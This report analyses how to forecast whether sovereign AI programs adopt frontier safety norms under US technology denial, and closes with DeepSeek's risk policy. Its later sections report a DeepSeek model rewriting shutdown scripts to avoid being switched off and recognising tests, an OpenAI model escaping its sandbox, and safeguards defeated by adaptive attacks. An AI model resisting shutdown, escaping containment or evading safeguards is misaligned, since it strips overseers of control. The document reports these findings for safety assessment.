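# Forecasting Whether Sovereign AI Programs Will Adopt or Discard Frontier Safety Norms

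## National AI programs, frontier safety practices and technology denial

Sovereign AI programs are government-backed efforts to build or control AI computing, models or data at home, so that a country depends less on foreign suppliers. They have multiplied since 2023, while nearly all of the most capable AI systems have come from companies in the United States and China. Over the same period, the leading developers, most of them American, have developed safety practices for their strongest models, such as publishing rules for themselves, testing for dangerous capabilities, allowing outside testing and sometimes holding back a release. The United States has also denied some countries the chips needed for advanced AI and, for a short time, the models themselves.

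A national AI program may adopt frontier safety practices, adapt them or discard them, and how supplier states have treated the program may influence that choice. Forecasting the choice requires fairly strict definitions, because people also use "sovereign AI", "AI safety" and "export controls" to refer to many things that don't affect it.

### What counts as sovereign AI

Governments apply the label "sovereign AI" to anything from a national supercomputer to a chatbot in the local language. The technology can be divided into layers. The computing layer consists of chips and the data centers that house them. The model layer consists of the trained systems, whose behavior depends on their parameters (or weights), the numbers set during training. The data layer consists of the text, speech and images that developers use to train the models.

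Almost no country controls every layer. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers lack terms for the "partial sovereignty" that countries have. India, for example, builds its own language models but runs them largely on American chips and cloud services. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, goes further and treats sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about AI, whoever built it. That may be good advice for a minister, but it is hard to score. A forecaster does better to assess the layers, because one can check whether a government paid for a model or a data center.

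The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks sovereign AI projects in a public index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. It defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's methodology document, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets deliberately low thresholds of $2 million in public money for infrastructure projects and $250,000 for model or data projects. A model project can qualify by adapting another developer's model, but a partnership that exists only in a press release does not qualify.

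CNAS's August 2026 update, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of them, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, although CNAS warns that the investment totals mix announced money with money already spent.

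CNAS excludes the United States and China because it set out to track everyone else. Its figures therefore describe the many programs that buy from these two leaders and don't cover China, the main target of American technology denial. CSET does count China's state-backed mix of models, chips and cloud services as sovereign AI, and a forecast about denial has to include it too.

### Which programs could raise frontier risks

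Frontier risks are the severe harms associated with the most capable AI models, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A program needs a model near the front of the field to pose these risks, and hardly any program in the CNAS index has one.

The index lists about 63 model projects. Only 25 name the model they started from, and most of those are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further, often on text in the national language. Fourteen of the 25 are based on Meta's Llama. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries.

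About 40 percent of model projects train a model from scratch. CNAS calls this a new high and attributes it to governments' worry that foreign providers might cut them off. The index also lists 21 such projects out of 63, which is closer to a third, so the 40 percent figure is approximate. All of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many.

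Parameter counts are a crude yardstick, so it is worth working through one of the larger entries. South Korea's A.X K1, from a consortium under SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at any moment, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb puts training effort at six operations per active parameter per token:

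6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

In January 2025, American officials set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced closed models. One of the larger sovereign models in the index used about a fiftieth of that, and the frontier has advanced since then.

Catching up by spending is difficult because the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If a government takes three years to assemble today's frontier budget, the price will have risen roughly eightfold to fortyfold by then. The government will also have trouble buying the machines, because the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to figures that Song and colleagues use, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

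China is the clear exception. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a July 2026 test in which British and American government testers ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 against a simulated corporate network. The full intrusion had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The model is behind the frontier, but it already has the kind of capability that safety practices are meant to catch.

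After China, the candidates are few and much weaker. The UAE has the money and a supply of American chips. South Korea has shown it can train a half-trillion-parameter model, and it is one of a handful of places with working projects at all three layers. Neither is within range now, but either could be if its chip supply held and its spending kept pace.

However, a government that cannot train a strong model can still gain its capabilities by downloading and adapting an open-weight one. So although most programs cannot train a model that poses frontier risks, a fair number could deploy one. For these programs, the relevant safety practice is what they test before deploying an adapted model.

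### Frontier safety norms and where they came from

Frontier safety norms are the practices that governments, researchers and the public have come to expect of developers of the most capable models. The main ones are published safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, and holding back releases that look too risky. The term is narrower than "AI regulation", which also covers privacy laws and bans on false content.

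The central frontier safety practice is the safety framework, in which a company names the capabilities that would worry it, sets a threshold for each, and describes the tests that would show a model nearing the threshold. The company also commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold, and to stopping if those safeguards fall short. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and several other companies followed voluntarily.

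Governments turned this company practice into something closer to an international norm at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

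Seven of the sixteen firms were headquartered outside the United States: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE, and Zhipu.ai in China. Several of them are central to their countries' sovereign AI efforts, so the norm had some formal reach into those programs from the start.

Two details of the Seoul text affect any forecast. The promises cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with a weaker model can comply without doing anything. Signatories are also to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", which leaves room for localization, the adoption of a foreign norm in a version that suits domestic institutions and priorities.

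*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025), from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments, four of which joined after the summit, but only twelve companies with a published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every best practice from its peers would have scored 54 percent.

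Law came last, with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, including its accompanying code of practice, now turning parts of the voluntary practice into duties for the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute still judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The timing suggests that legal deadlines prompt companies to act even in the countries where the norm began, so a forecaster should not expect persuasion alone to achieve more abroad.

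The norms also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Any question about whether a program has "adopted frontier safety norms" therefore needs to specify which year's norms.

### Technology denial and its objects

Technology denial occurs when a supplier state deliberately uses export controls, sanctions or withdrawn cooperation to keep a technology from another state or its firms. The term does not cover cases where a country cannot afford the chips or a company turns down its order for commercial reasons.

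What a supplier denies makes a large difference to what happens next.

Chips and the machines that make them are physical goods from a small number of factories. A supplier can count them and stop them at a border, but those already delivered keep working. A customer can also rent computing power in a third country without importing anything.

Model weights are files, so controls can do little to limit their spread once someone has published or stolen them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare them with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s and had largely given up controlling by 2000.

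Access to a running model is the easiest thing for a supplier to cut off, because the model stays on the supplier's servers and the user keeps nothing when the connection closes. This form of denial alarms even friendly governments for the same reason.

Expertise depends on people, so a state can deny it by forbidding its citizens to work for a foreign chipmaker, ending joint research or no longer training foreign staff. Safety knowledge spreads partly through the same people, so denying expertise affects safety norms more directly than denying chips does.

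American policy has touched all four in the space of about four years:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China's semiconductor, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* notes that the rule also limited the activities of "US persons", which is to say expertise.
- 2023: The United States extended the chip controls to countries that China might use as intermediaries, and began to require approval for advanced chips bound for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as the law firm O’Melveny sets out.
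- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for chip exports and put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control for the first time.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The 2022 and 2023 controls stayed.
- March 2026: The Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete AI packages for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the result as a dual track, with tighter review of chips alongside active promotion of American systems.
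- June 2026: The department demanded a license for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models, as described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and ended the measure on June 30.
- November 2026: BIS moved against rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights.

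Technology denial has never been total. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, which predates the November 2026 rule, lists what China could still obtain: some advanced chips under license, computing through third parties, open-source technology, and training for Chinese staff. How much a program is denied can also change within a month. Singapore and Thailand, which both have sovereign models built on Alibaba's Qwen, became subject to chip licensing on November 19, 2026.

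### Two hypotheses about what denial does

People who study these controls disagree about their effects, and the disagreement has two halves, one about capability and one about safety.

On the backfire view, technology denial shrinks the gap between the denied program and the leader. A government that has lost a supplier, or fears it will, finds the money and political will for a domestic replacement it would not otherwise have funded. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "Coercion invites exit" and cite satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might switch off GPS led Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own systems. On this view, denial also cuts the program off from safety norms, because it ends the joint work and daily contact through which engineers pick up each other's practices, and makes talk of safety sound like a pretext for holding a rival back.

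On the buying-time view, technology denial slows the arrival of dangerous capability. Frontier training needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, substitutes take years to develop, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, stated the official aim in a September 2022 speech quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025): "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The view also attributes norms to domestic causes. It holds that a government regulates AI because of its own accidents, politics and wish for control, and would do much the same with or without American chips.

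After the United States restricted the UAE's chip imports in 2023, the country reduced its reliance on Chinese technology, moved closer to American companies and aligned its security standards with Washington's, according to Joshi (2026) in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. This counts against a simple version of the backfire argument. It also counts against the claim that norms are purely domestic, since outside pressure plainly changed Emirati standards. But those standards concerned national security, not testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UAE was also responding to an offer of renewed access, and China has had much less of an offer.

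Each view also makes one claim about capability and another about safety norms, and either could be true without the other. Denial might slow a program's progress but also cut it off from safety practice, leaving a weaker program with worse safety habits. Or it might speed catch-up without changing the program's norms. The GPS story, even if convincing, is not evidence about safety frameworks, so the two effects need separate estimates.

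Which view is right may also depend on the forecast date. A chip ban could hold a program back for five years but leave it with its own chip industry after ten. The buying-time view would then be right for a 2028 forecast and the backfire view for a 2035 one.

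## Writing a question that can be resolved and scored

The question "Will China's AI program adopt safety norms?" doesn't specify a deadline, which company stands for the program, what that company has to do, or who decides whether it did. Two people could watch the same events until 2028 and reasonably give opposite answers. One could point to a Chinese company that signed an international pledge, and the other to the same company's failure to publish the framework it had pledged.

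A forecast can be scored only if two strangers would later agree on the answer. That takes a named actor, an act that outsiders can observe, a date and a source that settles the matter. Here is a version that has all four:

> On December 31, 2027, will Z.ai's public website have a document of its own, in any language, that names at least one dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and states what the company will do if a model reaches that threshold? A signed pledge or a filing with a regulator does not count. If the website is unclear or offline, the question resolves according to the latest AI Safety Index.

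Z.ai is a Beijing developer that signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai. Because the question is about what the website will "carry", it resolves "no" if Z.ai posts a document in 2026 and removes it in 2027. The question also lets the company choose how large a harm to address, because the leading developers disagree on that and using the word "catastrophic" without defining it would lead to a dispute. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion, and the document Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws sets it at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion.

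A question this precise covers less than people want to know. A company could post a vague framework and change nothing else. The usual remedy is to ask several narrow questions about progressively harder steps.

### The adoption ladder

The adoption ladder is a scale of six positions, from no commitment up to a release that a company delayed or restricted for safety reasons.

| Rung | Act | Condition for counting it |
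|---|---|---|
| 0 | No commitment | The developer has done none of the things below |
| 1 | Signed pledge | The company itself signed a text with promises about severe risks from its own models |
| 2 | Published framework | The document names a capability, a threshold and a response |
| 3 | Test results published at or before launch | The results cover dangerous capabilities and came out no later than the model |
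| 4 | Outside testing before release | A named outside organization had access to the model before the public did |
| 5 | Release delayed or restricted under the framework | The company tied the decision to a threshold in its own framework |

The rungs are ordered roughly by how much a developer gives up. Signing requires almost no sacrifice, while delaying a release can lose a company customers. Developers can skip rungs, for instance by publishing test results without ever writing a framework, so it is safer to code each rung separately as "yes", "no" or "no public evidence", and to ask about one rung at a time.

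For rung 4, the question writer has to decide what counts as independent testing. The Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index regularly grades AI companies, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and that outsiders finished testing at OpenAI only after the company had used the model widely in-house. A forecaster can reasonably count such tests if the question defines "release" as public release and the coder records who paid.

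Two OpenAI models from the summer of 2026 show where rung 5 begins. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it did so at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model. This restricted release on safety grounds does not count because the decision came from the government. OpenAI's handling of its next model, Astra, does count. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some work and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the "Critical" threshold of the company's own Preparedness Framework and needed stronger safeguards.

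The distinction will be harder to draw in a sovereign AI program, where a ministry may fund the developer, license its releases and sit on its board. Delays ordered by the state should go in a separate column. Otherwise, a developer would reach the top rung just because a regulator delayed its chatbot over its political answers.

### Discarding, never adopting and localizing

The two hypotheses about denial predict different ways for a program to end up on a low rung in 2028. If denial backfires, some programs should abandon practices they once had, whereas if norms are mainly domestic, programs should mostly keep the practices that suit their own governments.

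A developer counts as having discarded a norm only if there is a dated record of it reaching a rung and a later record of it withdrawing. Without the earlier record, the right code is "never adopted". A missed deadline is evidence of neither adoption nor withdrawal, because the developer hasn't delivered what it promised but may still do so.

A norm has been localized, not refused, if a domestic document serves the same purpose as the foreign one. The two are easy to confuse because the foreign document is missing in both cases. China has its own industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, and the institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as signatories. Signatories promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which is close to the Seoul promise to set thresholds. Signing is a localized version of rung 1, but it does not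 put a company on rung 2, because it is only a promise to define a baseline.

### Coding one company

Z.ai makes a good practice case, as of June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index it published that July.

**Z.ai gets a yes on rung 1** because the UK government counts it, under the name Zhipu.ai, among the Seoul signatories. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. His signature doesn't affect the code because it doesn't commit the company to anything about its own models.

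**Rung 2** resolves to no. More than a year after the Seoul deadline, the institute recorded Z.ai as a signatory whose framework "is not published".

**There is no public evidence for rungs 3 and 4.** The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment and found little of substance to assess. But they also called the company more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some measures against risks from models it uses internally. So Z.ai may well run tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

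**Rung 5: no.** A company cannot hold back a release under a published framework it doesn't have.

Z.ai therefore stood on rung 1. But an earlier grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute described the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Anyone who compared the two editions mechanically would conclude that Z.ai had discarded its framework. The company may have taken a document down, or the institute may have corrected a mistake or applied a stricter definition. Until someone produces the earlier document, the cautious code is "promised and not delivered". The code also needs checking against Z.ai's website on the day of any forecast, since the company has had months since June to publish something.

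### What the AI Safety Index can settle

The index is an obvious source for settling questions like these. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades into an overall score.

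This method cannot detect private testing. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. Three of those four are outside the United States, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of developer that a forecast about sovereign AI is likely to concern.

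Some of the indicators also reflect Western institutions and corporate habits. One tracks whether a company reported to a voluntary scheme run by the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. The three Chinese companies are marked "No Submission", with a note that they are not based in a G7 country. Others look for published whistleblowing policies and voluntary commitments. For this reason, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the approach penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls.

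The grades are expert judgments with no fixed weights. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. A grade can also change when the company has not, because this edition added two indicators and a new reviewer. The letter grades are an unreliable way to resolve a question because the report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

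The index is still a convenient record of simple facts, such as who signed a pledge and who published a framework. A forecaster should use those entries but not the grades, and it helps to check the original documents too. The index cites version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 took effect on May 26, eight days before the evidence cutoff.

The index cannot be used to resolve questions about many sovereign AI programs because it includes no company from the UAE, South Korea, Japan or India. DeepSeek could also drop out, since the institute kept it for only "one additional iteration" after it fell out of the top ten in capability. Questions about these developers need another source, usually the developer's own website, plus a named person or organization to rule on unclear cases. Questions about American developers are becoming easier to resolve. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,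 Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 gives government bodies power to check what companies claim about their risk practices.

### Fixing the version of the norm

Safety practices at the leading companies changed a good deal in 2026, and the biggest change was to the promise to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has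 a clear lead, the promise holds only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

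How much was lost is open to dispute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise already had an escape clause in a footnote. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", and the second extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Still, they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. On balance, they favor honesty about a promise the company was unlikely to keep.

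The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release, if it discloses the change publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm and remains more protective than those developers.

Yet in August 2026, a month after the index came out, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, even though it had weakened its pledge to pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This is one case, but it is a good reason to forecast promises and conduct separately, as the ladder does.

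This makes a loosely worded question hard to resolve. Suppose an Emirati developer publishes a framework in 2027 that promises to pause only if its competitors do. The framework omits the central commitment of Anthropic's 2025 policy but faithfully copies its 2026 policy. Or suppose a Korean developer that promised an unconditional pause in 2025 drops it in 2027. It has discarded the 2025 norm, but it has also done what the leaders did, so it would be odd to say it broke with them.

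A question keeps its meaning if it names the text and its date. For example, "a commitment to pause at least as strict as the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy" will mean the same thing in 2028 as it does now. The meaning of "in line with industry practice" will change over that time, as will that of "OpenAI's Preparedness Framework" without a version number. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. A forecaster who also wants to know whether a program is keeping up with the leaders can write a second question that lists the leaders by name and uses their policies as they stand on the closing date.

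### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition is met. It suits this subject because the argument about denial concerns two futures, one in which the United States keeps its controls and one in which it eases them.

Let A be the event that Z.ai's website carries a framework on December 31, 2027. Let C be the condition that exporters need an American license to send advanced chips to China throughout 2027, according to the Commerce Department's published rules. The forecaster then estimates the probability of A if C holds, written P(A | C), and the probability of A if it does not. With an estimate of how likely C is, the two combine into an overall forecast:

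P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

With numbers invented for the arithmetic, say 15 percent if the controls stay, 30 percent if they don't, and a 90 percent chance that they stay:

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.165

or about 17 percent.

The gap between 15 and 30 percent may have a cause other than the controls. Washington is more likely to ease controls in a year when relations with Beijing are good, and Chinese companies would probably also have more contact with foreign safety researchers that year. The gap could therefore appear even if chips had no influence on safety practice. A forecaster who wants to isolate the effect of the controls has to hold some other circumstances fixed, for example by assuming in both cases that the two governments are holding regular talks on AI.

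A conditional forecast is also void if its condition fails, so nobody scores it. In the example above, the estimate for eased controls has a 90% chance of never being tested, although the policy debate depends on it. The evidence for that estimate has to come from past cases.

### The Brier score

Once the date arrives, the standard way to grade a probability is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster writes each probability as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of the squared differences over N questions:

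Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets exactly 0.25.

Here are three forecasts about Z.ai for the end of 2027, with imaginary outcomes:

| Event | Forecast (p) | Outcome (o) | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website carries a framework | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Outside organization tests a model before release | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
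| Dangerous-capability results come out with a new model | 0.30 | 1 | 0.49 |

The squared errors add up to 0.54, so the Brier score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time, despite a bad miss on the third event. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the forecaster had put the third event at 2 percent, its squared error would have been 0.96 and the average about 0.34, which is worse than 0.25.

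It also rewards honesty. If a forecaster truly believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on what she reports, so she does best by setting p equal to q. Exaggerating or hedging toward 50 percent can only make her expected score worse.

A low score doesn't necessarily show skill. If only one event in ten happens, someone who knows only that and always answers 10 percent will average 0.09. Most rungs above the second will probably be rare outcomes for sovereign AI programs, so a forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score from always answering the base rate. Questions about the same company also tend to resolve the same way, because a developer that publishes a framework is more likely to publish its test results too, so ten questions about Z.ai are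 much weaker evidence of skill than ten questions spread over ten developers.

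## Measuring the starting point in China, the main target of denial

Chinese developers have published safety test results for very few of the hundreds of AI models they have released since 2021. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results specific to the model for 31 releases (3.6 percent), and only nine (1.1 percent) had them by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that the firm could match to the model.

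For the models that matter most, 1.1 percent is probably too low a base rate for rung 3 of the adoption ladder, which is publishing results at or before launch. The nine companies released about 95 models each, and most of those must have been small versions, updates and specialized tools, because no developer releases 95 flagships in under six years. If each company had released ten flagships (an invented number) and all nine launch-day results were for flagships, the flagship rate would be 9 out of 90, or 10 percent.

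The totals also combine results from 2021 through 2026. No company had published a safety framework before September 2023, so a Chinese developer that published nothing in 2021 was behaving like every other developer. The totals don't show whether the nine launch-day results all date from the past year or are spread evenly over the whole period. A recent increase would justify a much higher probability for 2027 than a steady rate would.

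The count of nine could also be too high. Rung 3 requires results on dangerous capabilities, and some of the published "safety results" may only show how often a chatbot refuses to write something offensive.

Companies may also test without publishing. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology outlet, relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope or timing. Experts told the outlet that Chinese firms keep such findings private to avoid shaking market confidence, whereas American companies publish theirs partly to help raise money. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, mentions a similar anonymous claim about DeepSeek and puts the chance that the company runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. Both accounts could be right, since DeepSeek may have run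 tests that fall short of the state of the art. "No public evidence" remains the correct code for most of the 813.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company restated its commitment to open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and much of the policy concerns which models it will let people download.

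The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (large-scale persuasion or deception), and loss of control (including a model copying or improving itself on its own). For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. This comes from *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

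DeepSeek approves hosted and open-weight releases separately, so a model approved for the company's own website may still be rejected for download. DeepSeek runs filters, usually called guardrails, around its hosted models, but downloading the weights doesn't include those filters. The company therefore tests the model again with the filters off before an open-weight release.

The conditions for releasing weights depend on how the model compares with other companies' models:

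| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of red lines (limits on acceptable risk), safeguards that preferably still work after download, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
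| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which the company records internally, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek gives a model a separate tier for each risk area, because a model with middling overall scores could still lead in one dangerous skill. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company says it will not go ahead and may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

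The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts as needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the staff who run safety evaluations to be organizationally independent of those who manage releases. Each future release is to come with a model card, a short public document that will confirm DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release.

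This is enough for rung 2, which requires a published document that names a capability, a threshold and a response. A Chinese developer had no framework of its own on December 2 but had one by December 3.

But the thresholds are unusual because they rise as rival open-weight models improve. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that two successive Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, scored 77.2 and 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Suppose DeepSeek's next model scored 80 and, for simplicity, that this test alone decided the cyber tier. If GLM-5.2 were still the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek's model would be in L2 and would need the committee's approval. With GLM-5.3 available for download, the same model would be in L1, even though it would be just as dangerous.

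DeepSeek can defend this on the grounds that if attackers can already download something stronger, holding back a weaker model protects few people. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its safeguards, within limits, in response to what others release. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. DeepSeek's evaluators do have to record both the extra risk a model adds and its contribution to accumulated risk. Tracking accumulated risk could in principle keep standards from falling, but the policy doesn't specify how much would be too much.

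DeepSeek relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish the safety-margin analysis for an L3 model. A company could record a margin of almost any size and still comply. 程 points out that the whole industry has yet to work out how to quantify the margin. Western frameworks are often vague too, so DeepSeek's vagueness is no reason to deny it rung 2.

### An outside test, three months late

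Before publishing the policy, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specializes in AI safety, to evaluate its flagship model, V4 Pro 0813. The fee did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

Some of the findings were unflattering. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points. Concordia also found that the model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

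The shutdown figure may be a poor guide to the model's behavior outside testing, because Concordia saw frequent signs that the model recognized it was taking a test, especially on the shutdown benchmark. However, the finding has some support from earlier reporting. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a month earlier that a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier versions but still able to disable software meant to shut it down.

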